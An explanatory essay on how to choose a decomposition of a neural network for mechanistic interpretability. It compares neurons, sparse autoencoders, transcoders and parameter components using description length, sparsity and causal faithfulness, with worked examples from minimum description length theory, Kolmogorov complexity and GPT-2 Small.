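# Choosing a decomposition of a neural network by description length, sparsity and causal faithfulness

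## Why a network can be split into parts in many ways

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that are adjusted during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how the trained network works, since training doesn't produce an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reverse engineering in three steps, which are to break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The first step is a decomposition, meaning a way of writing the network's internal numbers as a combination of simpler parts. Researchers have several methods for doing this and don't agree on which is correct. The methods yield different parts from the same network, so anyone using the results needs a reason to prefer one method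 over another.

For years this was the central project of the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team has since turned to work with more immediate uses in AI safety. Choosing a decomposition remains an open problem.

### Weights, activations and superposition

A network's numbers come in two kinds. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes, and they change with every input. In a simple layer the two meet in one formula:

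h = σ(Wx)

Here x is the list of numbers (a vector) that enters the layer, W is a table of weights (a matrix), and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result h holds the layer's activations, and each entry of h is a neuron. Language models alternate many such layers, known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, with attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use for tests, passes 768 numbers from layer to layer for each word or piece of a word.

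Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features (recognisable properties of the input) that look unrelated. Early researchers had hoped that each neuron would represent a single feature. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

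For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose later layers detect a feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction, then using a ReLU to set negative values to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the measurement is 1 along its own direction and −½ along each of the others, so only the first feature is detected. If two features are present at strength 1, each measures ½ and the absent one measures −1, so the correct two are still detected, but at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their vectors sum to zero and none is detected. The hypothesis therefore requires each feature to be active only rarely.

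Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues against superposition in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The best-known examples of polysemantic neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and Cammarata says superposition was the wrong explanation for them. With ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, and no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues had already said it was unclear whether superposition is fundamentally valid or merely a useful idea. The dispute matters here because superposition is the main reason to look beyond neurons.

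### Four kinds of parts

Neurons are the candidate parts that take the least work to obtain, since the architecture supplies them and they need no further training. Recent evidence has strengthened the case for using them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned dictionaries meant to replace them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a large open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

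A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Leaving out a constant offset, it approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f(x) is a non-negative number that is zero on most inputs. One direction together with its activation is a latent. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the amount of latent activity. The researcher chooses the dictionary size m, so even this one method gives many decompositions of the same activations. For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small alone, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

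A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary as an SAE, but it learns to produce a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reproducing the activations it receives. Its latents therefore stand in for the layer's computation, though in a different mathematical form from the layer itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) objects that this difference makes it hard to relate a transcoder's description of the computation to the weights that perform it.

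Bushnaq and colleagues' own method splits a network's weights into parameter components, which are vectors in weight space that add up to those weights. Because each component would take as much memory as the whole network, the method works with smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, so it reads from one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the outgoing ones. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights is a weak constraint by itself, because a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require, among other things, that as few components as possible matter on any one input. They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

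### The same activations in two dictionaries

For activations too, more than one dictionary can give an exact reconstruction. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives a toy case with two yes-or-no features, A and B. Suppose that A adds the vector a = (1, 0) to the activations of two neurons and that B adds b = (0, 1). A dictionary containing only a and b reconstructs all four possible activation vectors exactly. So does a dictionary that also contains c = (1, 1), which is active in place of a and b when both features are present.

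| Activations | Features present | Dictionary {a, b} | Dictionary {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | neither | nothing active | nothing active |
| (1, 0) | A | a | a |
| (0, 1) | B | b | b |
| (1, 1) | A and B | a + b | c |

Both dictionaries reproduce every vector without error, but they differ in L0, the average number of parts active on one input. If the four cases are equally common, L0 is 1 for the first dictionary and 0.75 for the second. In general, the second dictionary's L0 is lower by the probability that A and B occur together. A researcher who looks only at sparsity will therefore always choose the second, even though a and b can already express everything c can.

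Leask and colleagues describe a larger version with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents has one for each colour and one for each shape, so representing a blue square takes two latents. It takes only one in a dictionary of nine, which has a latent for each combination.

### Why readability is a poor sole judge

Someone inspecting either of those dictionaries would probably approve of it. "Blue" and "square" are clear labels, and so is "blue square". Readability can rule out a part that nobody can describe, but it is little help in choosing between two dictionaries whose parts can all be described.

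Ayonrinde and colleagues note that ratings are also often expensive to collect, whether from people or automated systems, and are not differentiable. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter a numerical score, then adjusts the weights to improve that score, and this calculation can't be done with a human rating. Researchers therefore train for sparsity and hope that the resulting parts are readable, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that sparsity stops corresponding to interpretability when training optimizes it strongly enough.

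It is also unclear what a rater should count as one concept. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as proof that neurons mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour common to both. The same activations can therefore be described as a response to two concepts or to one.

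Estimates for whole models have changed just as much. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons in a language model counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) have one main function. Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, but Cammarata grants that the figure also depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

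How interpretable neurons appear also depends on how the question is asked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of only at what makes it fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons were less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. These results concern different networks and questions, so they do not strictly contradict one another, but they make it hard to treat interpretability as a fixed quantity for choosing between two decompositions.

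### Measurable criteria

The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns the preference for simple explanations into a count of bits. For data D and a hypothesis M, it recommends the hypothesis with the smallest value of

L(M) + L(D given M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D given M) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. For example, sending a string of 1,000 binary digits one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the string alternates between 0 and 1 except at ten places, a short rule ("alternate") plus a list of the exceptions takes far fewer, since ten bits are enough to name any one position. A hypothesis that copied out the whole string would reduce L(D given M) to zero but raise L(M) to 1,000 bits. The sum therefore penalises both memorising the data and describing it badly.

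Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to SAEs by imagining that someone must send activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary, which corresponds to M, and then the latent activations for each input, from which the friend rebuilds the original vectors to within an acceptable error. In the toy case with A and B, the answer now depends on the data, because {a, b} gives the shorter description when the two features are nearly independent and {a, b, c} does when they usually occur together. This does not prove that the shortest description tells us the most about the network. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that description length might be a better target than sparsity, but add that perhaps no such proxy is sufficient.

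Criteria for choosing a decomposition fall into three families. The first, description length, is the total number of bits that a decomposition needs in a code fixed beforehand. The second weighs sparsity, meaning how few parts are active on an average input, against reconstruction error. The third, causal faithfulness, holds when intervening on the parts, such as by switching some off, changes the network's output in the way the decomposition implies. The toy case shows why causal faithfulness is separate from the other two. The table is correct whether or not any later layer uses "A and B" as a unit, and finding out whether one does requires an experiment on the network.

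### Ranking candidates and identifying an answer

A criterion can rank the decompositions a researcher has without determining a single best one among all possible decompositions. If it does determine a single best one, the decomposition is identifiable. For this purpose, two decompositions count as the same if they differ only in the order of their parts or in scale, as when a direction doubles in length and its activations halve.

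The four vectors in the table illustrate both claims. Suppose first that the criterion is to reconstruct them exactly with the fewest dictionary entries. This ranks {a, b} above {a, b, c}. But the pair (2, −1) and (−1, 2) does as well as {a, b}. Two thirds of the first plus one third of the second make (1, 0), the reverse proportions make (0, 1), and one of each makes (1, 1). Infinitely many other pairs also work, so the criterion ranks dictionaries without identifying a unique best one.

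If the criterion is now exact reconstruction with the lowest L0, each of the three non-zero vectors needs at least one active part. One part per vector is enough only if there is an entry pointing along each of them, so {a, b, c} is the only best answer, apart from adding entries that are never active.

Many researchers have hoped to find a canonical set of units, which Leask and colleagues define as one that is unique (it has no equally good variants), complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (its members do not divide into smaller ones). A criterion can select a single decomposition that is not canonical. In the toy case, the second criterion selects only {a, b, c}, which covers everything that occurs but is not atomic, because c is just a plus b.

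A ranking of decompositions is enough for someone who wants a workable tool, but not for someone who wants to say that a network really consists of certain parts. For practical use, Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, and are uncertain whether such units exist at all. Bushnaq and colleagues regard components that meet all their requirements as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms.

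## Deciding what is described and in which code

Ranking decompositions by description length requires first choosing what to describe and which code to use to convert the description into bits. Different choices can lead to different rankings of the same candidates.

### Four objects a short description could have

Researchers have proposed shortening descriptions of a network's activations, the weights it uses on an input, the computation it performs, and the explanation a person receives.

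In the protocol of Ayonrinde and colleagues, the receiver reconstructs only a layer's activations. The length of the message therefore depends on the statistics of those activations, including correlations that come from the text and that later layers may ignore. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, generalises this concern, arguing that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations rather than the features the model uses in its computations.

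Bushnaq and colleagues shorten a description of the network's weights. For each input, this description consists of the subcomponents the network needs to produce its output, plus an index identifying them. However, they ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the nonlinear transformations from input to output, and they call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy measure" for the computation's description length.

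For example, suppose one subcomponent contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1 to a different ReLU neuron. The neurons return 1 and 0, and a reader can work out either result without knowing about the other subcomponent. If both contribute to the same neuron instead, it receives 1 − 1 = 0 and returns 0, so the effect of each subcomponent depends on the other. Listing the weights takes the same number of bits in both cases, but the second computation takes more explaining.

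Bushnaq and colleagues encourage simple subcomponents by limiting each to rank one and by adding a training penalty called frequency minimality. They have no reason to think these proxies are the best, and they say that finding a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is remains an open problem. Their circuit diagrams do not provide such a measure either. The diagrams are attribution graphs, which show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given input but omit the function that connects them. Nobody can calculate the network's output from such a graph without running the original network, so a small attribution graph does not by itself give a short description of the computation.

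The length of an explanation also depends on who receives it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore measure it relative to a background theory, which covers what the listener already knows. "This part detects the subjunctive" is a complete explanation for a linguist, but other listeners may need to be told what the subjunctive is. They also warn that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, so a single number and a matrix of a million numbers can each count as one entity. Conciseness is the number of bits in the explanation as stated, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A page of the digits of π is long by conciseness but short by Kolmogorov complexity, because a few lines of code can generate it.

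### The choices that fix a code

A code gives each item that a sender might transmit its own string of bits. In a prefix-free code, no string is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. This requirement limits how short the strings can be. According to Kraft's inequality, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, use to derive the limits of compression, strings of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … are possible exactly when

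2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1

Once the sum reaches 1, shortening one string means lengthening another. The inequality also links codes to probabilities. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains that for any probability distribution there is a code in which an item of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, apart from rounding. Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing an assumed probability distribution.

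One code for a decomposition with four parts gives each part 2 bits, which amounts to assuming that all four are equally common. Another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which fits frequencies of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The second code averages 1.75 bits if the parts have those frequencies, but 2.25 bits if they are equally common, which is worse than the first code's 2. So the second code gives a shorter average description to a candidate that concentrates its activity on a few parts.

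Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate each latent's distribution from the data instead of imposing one distribution on every candidate. They then add up the resulting average lengths, treating the latents as independent. But the receiver also needs those distributions to decode the message. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff point out that the usual formula for average length applies when the frequencies are already known, and that the number of bits needed to state each frequency grows with the logarithm of the message's length.

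An error tolerance is also necessary. The standard MDL sum includes the length of the corrections for every error, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues leave errors within the tolerance uncorrected. Their tolerance can limit either the reconstruction error or the damage to the network's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) defend minimising length under a limit on error instead of minimising the sum. Their reason is that the researcher already has the complete network, without the noise found in measurements of the natural world.

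Nothing in the network determines how large the tolerance should be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a single decomposition could provide a range of descriptions, from a rough one that uses only the most important subcomponents to a long one that recovers the network's full performance. It also matters where the tolerance applies. A transcoder has to match the component it replaces, whereas an attribution graph built from transcoder-like parts may have to match only the network's final output. Gauderis and colleagues note that matching each component separately rules out any part that spans several components.

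Most real numbers would take infinitely many bits to write out exactly, so the description length depends on the precision chosen. Ayonrinde and colleagues round the latent activations as coarsely as the error tolerance allows, which left about 5 bits for each non-zero number in an experiment on handwritten digits. The result can depend on whether every candidate gets the same precision. Suppose one candidate uses 10 numbers that need 12 bits each to stay within the tolerance, and another uses 20 numbers that need only 5 bits each. With precision set separately, the second is shorter, at 100 bits against 120. At a common 12 bits per number, the second takes 240 bits and the first is shorter. Scores for splits of the weights depend on a similar setting.

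The last choice is whether to count the list of parts in the total description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues observe that the sender transmits an SAE's dictionary only once, so its share of the total becomes negligible with enough data, but that can require a lot of data. At 8 bits for each of a latent's 768 numbers, the smallest of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries (768 latents) takes about 4.7 million bits and the largest (98,304 latents) about 604 million. If the largest saved 100 bits per token compared with the smallest, it would take about 6 million tokens to make up the difference in dictionary size.

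The argument also fails if the list grows with the data. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a deliberately absurd decomposition with a separate component for each training input, built to reproduce the network's output on that input alone. Only one component matters at a time, so the description of any single input is very short if the list is left out of the description length. They exclude this decomposition with a causal test, but including the list would also count against it.

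### Kolmogorov complexity and its additive constant

One way to avoid choosing among codes would be to allow every possible description and take the shortest. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program in the general-purpose programming language U that prints x and stops. It still depends on U, but only to a limited extent. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

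|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that runs programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of a short program in V gives a program in U. In Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's version, this adds 2e + 1 bits, where e is the length of the interpreter and the doubling marks where the interpreter ends. The number of added bits is the same however long x is. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) describes the usual practice of leaving out the label U and speaking of "the" Kolmogorov complexity, defined up to a constant.

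The constant hardly matters for strings of unlimited length, but a researcher compares a finite number of finite descriptions. Suppose that description A has complexity 100 in language U and description B has complexity 110, so A is simpler by 10 bits. A second language, V, has two rules: the one-bit program 0 prints B, and any program that starts with 1 runs its remaining bits as a program in U. V is still general-purpose because it can run any U program with one extra bit in front.

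| | Language U | Language V |
|---|---|---|
| Description A | 100 bits | 101 bits |
| Description B | 110 bits | 1 bit |

The order has reversed, and the invariance theorem still holds, with c = 109. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the general method of modifying a language so that a very short program triggers a chosen long one. *LT^2C^2* (2013) concludes that for any given sequence some machine minimizes its complexity, and calls this dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

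V is contrived. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would hardly depend on which one was used. A change of language can reverse the ranking of two descriptions only if their lengths differ by at most 2c. If one candidate saves bits on every input, the gap grows with the data and eventually exceeds that limit. But as long as c is unspecified, we can't say how much data that takes, and a lead of a few dozen bits is weak evidence.

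The theorem does not cover the codes used to score decompositions, because they are not general-purpose languages. For a latent that is active on one input in a thousand, a code that uses one bit per input to record whether the latent is active needs 1,000 bits per thousand inputs, while a code suited to the latent's frequency needs about 11. This difference grows without limit as the number of inputs increases.

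In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a privileged language by assuming that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. The method was to let universal computers emulate one another at random and see how often each appeared in the long run. Müller proved that no stable long-run frequencies exist for the set of all computers, and the reason suggests that every other attempt to remove the constants that depend on the choice of machine must also fail. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme, and describes it as easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. Someone comparing decompositions therefore still has to argue for a choice of code.

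### Why nobody can compute the ideal length

Even with a fixed language, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to measure all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a billion bits. The second program needs only the measuring routine, a loop and the number one billion, so it is far shorter than a billion bits. But it prints a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction.

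The length of the shortest program that prints a string can be approximated only from above. A researcher can run all programs up to some length for a limited time and keep the shortest that prints the string, and more time can only improve the answer. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff explain that this process reaches the true value after a finite number of steps, but that no one can calculate in advance how many. A compressed description of a decomposition therefore proves that a description of that length exists, but a rival with a longer known description may still have a shorter one that no one has found.

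Grünwald argues in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that idealised MDL is unusable in practice because it is uncomputable and because it depends on the description language. Practical MDL uses restricted codes, in which one can always compute the shortest description, but every such code misses some regularities.

### A code for a whole family of hypotheses

Restricted codes bring back the problem of arbitrariness. Grünwald acknowledges that a hypothesis may have a long description in one code and a short one in another, which leaves the two-part sum L(M) + L(D given M) "in danger of becoming arbitrary". The modern remedy, refined MDL, assigns one code to a whole family of hypotheses instead of transmitting an individual hypothesis. It chooses the code that minimizes the worst-case extra description length compared with the family's best-fitting member.

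Two tosses of a coin of unknown bias illustrate this. Two heads have probability 1 under a coin that always lands heads, and two tails have probability 1 under a coin that always lands tails. One head and one tail in a given order are most probable under a fair coin, which gives them probability ¼. Over the four possible sequences, these maximum probabilities add up to 2.5, so they are not a valid distribution, but dividing each by 2.5 gives one, with values 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Every sequence now takes log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32, more bits to encode than it would with its own best coin. The number of extra bits measures how flexible the family of coins is, and it does not depend on how we describe a particular coin.

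Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that refined MDL prescribes a specific code. This is convincing for coin flips but less so for activations, which are unbounded. Grünwald and Roos note that for almost every standard family of distributions on unbounded data, the total needed to normalize the code is infinite. Making it finite requires weighting the hypotheses with a "luckiness function", which the user has to choose. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) observes that a complexity measure built this way varies with the chosen function, and selects from a family of such codes using an optimality criterion. This narrows the choice, but the researcher still has to pick the family and the criterion.

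### Representation complexity and interpretation complexity

Gauderis and colleagues explicitly include the human listener in the calculation. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. Each box is a component with a concrete function attached, while the diagram itself records only how the boxes connect. They decompose the network by redrawing the diagram with simpler boxes while keeping the overall function the same, up to a tolerance.

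The representation complexity of a diagram is the cost of its wiring plus the cost of the function in each box:

L_rep = L(diagram) + L(box 1) + L(box 2) + …

The interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to describe how those functions translate into terms that a person understands. L_rep depends only on the model and the code, and L_int also depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the two together set an upper limit on the length of the explanation:

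L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int

The proof has two steps. First, an explanation comes from applying an interpretation method to the network's function, so a description of the function and the method is enough to determine the explanation. Second, a description of every box and how the boxes connect is enough to determine the network's function. The equivalent results for Kolmogorov complexity hold only up to an additive constant, which Gauderis and colleagues omit from their statement.

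From this they derive a parsimony criterion. Redrawing diagram M as M′ gives a total that is no larger exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

The bits saved on the representation must be at least as many as any extra bits needed for interpretation. A new diagram may not meet this condition if it saves bits by replacing components that closely match human concepts with nonlinear ones that don't.

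Gauderis and colleagues work through a classifier that turns 64 input numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. One version is a single dense box with 256 weights. An entangled version uses 208 weights in several boxes, and its colour output receives information from the animal pathway. A refined version removes that connection and has 200 weights. Counting boxes and wires together, the diagrams have 3, 10 and 9 elements. At 8 bits per weight and 16 per element, the refined version is the shortest. Gauderis and colleagues say that the specific constants matter less than the direction of the inequality, but changing only the price of an element changes the direction of some of the comparisons:

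| Bits per box or wire | Single dense box | Entangled | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (Gauderis and colleagues) | 2,096 | 1,824 | 1,744 |
| 64 | 2,240 | 2,304 | 2,176 |
| 96 | 2,336 | 2,624 | 2,464 |

At 96 bits per element, the best choice is to leave the classifier whole. The refined version still has a shorter description than the entangled one in every row, and it would however many bits the code assigned to each weight and element, because it has fewer of both. The comparison does depend on the code's constants when one candidate has fewer weights but more wiring.

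The criterion compares upper limits on the length of an explanation, so a diagram with a lower limit can still have a longer explanation. For example, redrawing a diagram could lower the limit from 100 bits to 90 while the actual explanation grows from 60 bits to 80. The lower limit guarantees only that an explanation of at most 90 bits exists.

### Human judgement inside the code

Since L_int is hard to measure, Gauderis and colleagues look for conditions under which minimising L_rep alone is safe. Their solution is a comonotonic code, with which interpreting M′ takes no more bits than interpreting M whenever the code makes M′ no longer than M. Replacing M with an M′ that has a shorter representation then always satisfies the parsimony criterion, because it doesn't lengthen the interpretation.

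The result is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the condition that the code is comonotonic. Suppose a code gives one decomposition 50 bits and another 60, and a person needs 30 bits to interpret the first and 10 to interpret the second. The totals are 80 and 70, so the shorter representation has the worse total. To make the code comonotonic, someone has to change it so that the second decomposition is shorter, and the only reason to do so is that the person finds the first harder to interpret. The condition also applies to ties, since two representations of equal length must be equally hard to interpret. A code that meets the condition therefore already contains the ranking by interpretability that it was supposed to help find. Gauderis and colleagues state that even the code in the classifier example is not comonotonic. There they rely on a separate judgement that disentangling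 the colour output does not make the network harder to interpret.

In practice, they propose a code that favours properties they expect to be interpretable, such as sparsity, low dimension or hierarchy. They base this expectation on what they call the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its data. They also cite several studies in which compression produced interpretable parts.

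Gauderis and colleagues anticipate the objection that this assumes what it should prove. They reply that none of their formal results assumes explanatory optimism. If a model has no simpler interpretation, it will have no shorter representation under a comonotonic code, and that result is informative. Readers who do not share the belief can treat the preference as a luckiness function, a hope that sacrifices some efficiency if it is wrong but leaves the worst-case guarantees intact.

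The reply succeeds as a defence of the theorem, which applies only if the code is comonotonic, but it does not show that any code in use is comonotonic. A failure to compress is evidence about human understanding only if the code tracks human understanding, and a code that merely rewards sparsity could assign a shorter length to a representation that nobody can read. The guarantees that come with a luckiness function do not help, because they limit how many bits are wasted on encoding the data and have no bearing on whether people understand the parts. To check that a code is comonotonic, a researcher would have to measure how hard people find it to understand at least a sample of the representations it ranks. That requires the same kind of human ratings that description length was meant to replace, although they might be needed only once, to set the code, and not for every new candidate.

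## Computing the description length of a sparse dictionary

Ayonrinde and colleagues settle these choices for SAEs in a procedure that gives each candidate a length in bits. The procedure assumes that the dictionary adds almost no bits and that each latent has its own code, even if some often fire together. Either assumption can change the ranking.

### The procedure

The procedure has five steps:

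1. Choose a tolerance for the reconstruction error or for the network's prediction loss. With a small dataset, measure the reconstruction error on test data that the SAE did not see in training.
2. Train several SAEs that meet the tolerance, varying the dictionary size and the sparsity.
3. Round the latent activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Calculate each SAE's description length from how often each latent takes each rounded value.
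5. Select the SAE with the shortest description.

Step 4 uses entropy, which is the shortest average length that a code can achieve when sender and receiver both know the frequencies. If a latent takes the rounded value α with probability p(α), its entropy is the sum of

−p(α) log₂ p(α)

over all its values. The description length of the SAE is the total over all its latents.

For a quick estimate that does not require the frequencies, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper bound:

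description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each non-zero activation. Each active latent takes log₂ D bits to identify and B bits to give its strength. An SAE usually needs a larger dictionary to lower L0 without increasing the error, which raises the number of bits per active latent, but only with the logarithm of the dictionary size. With B = 7 and D = 25,000, each active latent takes 21.6 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so the total description gets shorter if L0 falls by more than about 4.4%.

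### Understanding the parts separately

The shortest possible code might be one that nobody could read. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each part without looking at the others. If e(z) is the explanation of a latent activation z, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Adding explanations can mean putting words side by side, so that "blue" and "square" make "blue square". The requirement exists because human memory is limited. A dictionary of 25,000 latents contains about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn how the members of each pair interact.

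The decoder of an SAE turns latents back into activations by adding one direction for each active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that every SAE with such a linear decoder meets the requirement. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the contribution of one latent could then depend on all the others. Even a linear decoder guarantees only that the latents' contributions to the activation vector add up. Their effects on the network's output may not add up, because later layers are nonlinear.

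Ayonrinde and colleagues also infer from independent additivity that the description length of a set of latents is the sum of their separate entropies. This does not follow. If "blue" and "square" often occur together, a sender can encode the combination as one short string of bits, and the receiver can decode it into two latents that still have separate meanings. Adding the entropies is therefore an extra assumption about the code. *The Information Sieve* (2015) notes that encoding statistically independent variables separately is as efficient as encoding them together, so the assumption does not lengthen the description if the latents are independent.

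### The GPT-2 figures

To illustrate the bound, Ayonrinde and colleagues use an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. jbloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs* describes 12 such SAEs. Each has about 25,000 latents, 32 times the 768 numbers in an activation vector, and was trained on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The layer 8 SAE has an L0 of 65. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare it with sending the raw activations and with an extremely sparse dictionary that has one entry for every possible context of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so that dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ entries, with exactly one active at a time.

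| Way of sending one token's activations | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + 14.610) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry per context, as published | 7 × 128 × 15.617 | 13,993 |
| One entry per context, by the bound | 7 + 128 × 15.617 | 2,006 |

The published figure for the context dictionary, 13,993 bits, is wrong because it comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, whereas the bound adds them. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, but the context dictionary's description is now shorter than that of the raw activations, instead of being by far the longest of the three.

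The 2,006-bit bound for the context dictionary is too high because it treats all strings of 128 tokens as equally likely, though most are gibberish. GPT-2 Small's average prediction loss is about 3.3 nats, or 4.8 bits, per token. A code based on its predictions would therefore need only about 610 bits to identify a typical context, less than half the SAE's 1,405. The main objection to this dictionary is its size, more than 10⁶⁰¹ entries, which the bound barely reflects.

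The SAE's figure is also too high, because naming 65 latents one after another specifies an order, which carries no information. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the possible sets of active parts. There are about 2⁶⁴⁷ ways to choose 65 latents from 25,000, so naming the set takes about 647 bits instead of 950. Adding 455 bits for the strengths brings the total to about 1,102. The entropy version gives nearly the same result. If every latent is active equally often, the 25,000 yes-or-no decisions take 652 bits, and the total is 1,107 with the strengths included. The total is lower if some latents are active more often than others. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on storing ReLU activations compactly, derives the same two-part sum and notes that correlations between positions can only lower the true entropy.

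The figure for raw activations needs two corrections. Ayonrinde and colleagues use 7 bits instead of 8 because latent activations are never negative and so need no sign bit. Raw activations can be negative, so they need 8 bits each, for a total of 6,144 bits.

The other correction matters more. The SAE recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the raw figure allows for no error beyond rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason. To see how unfair, suppose that the raw activations may have the same error. For a number with a bell-shaped distribution, an ideal code needs

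½ log₂(1/δ)

bits to keep the squared error down to a fraction δ of the variance. With δ = 0.07 this is 1.92 bits per number, or about 1,473 for all 768. That is an upper limit for an ideal code, since activations that are correlated or vary by different amounts need fewer bits. At equal error, then, most of the SAE's apparent advantage over raw activations disappears. The SAE may still be shorter, but establishing that would take a comparison at a common tolerance, which is what steps 1 and 2 of the procedure call for.

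### The cost of the dictionary

The context dictionary is imaginary, but a smaller version is easy to build. Record the activation vectors for one million tokens and make each vector a dictionary entry. Every recorded token then needs one active latent, and the bound gives

1 × (7 + log₂ 1,000,000) ≈ 27 bits

This description is about one fiftieth as long as the SAE's and has no reconstruction error on the recorded tokens. It is useless as a decomposition because it only copies the data, but a criterion that ignores the dictionary's length and measures error on the same tokens would choose it.

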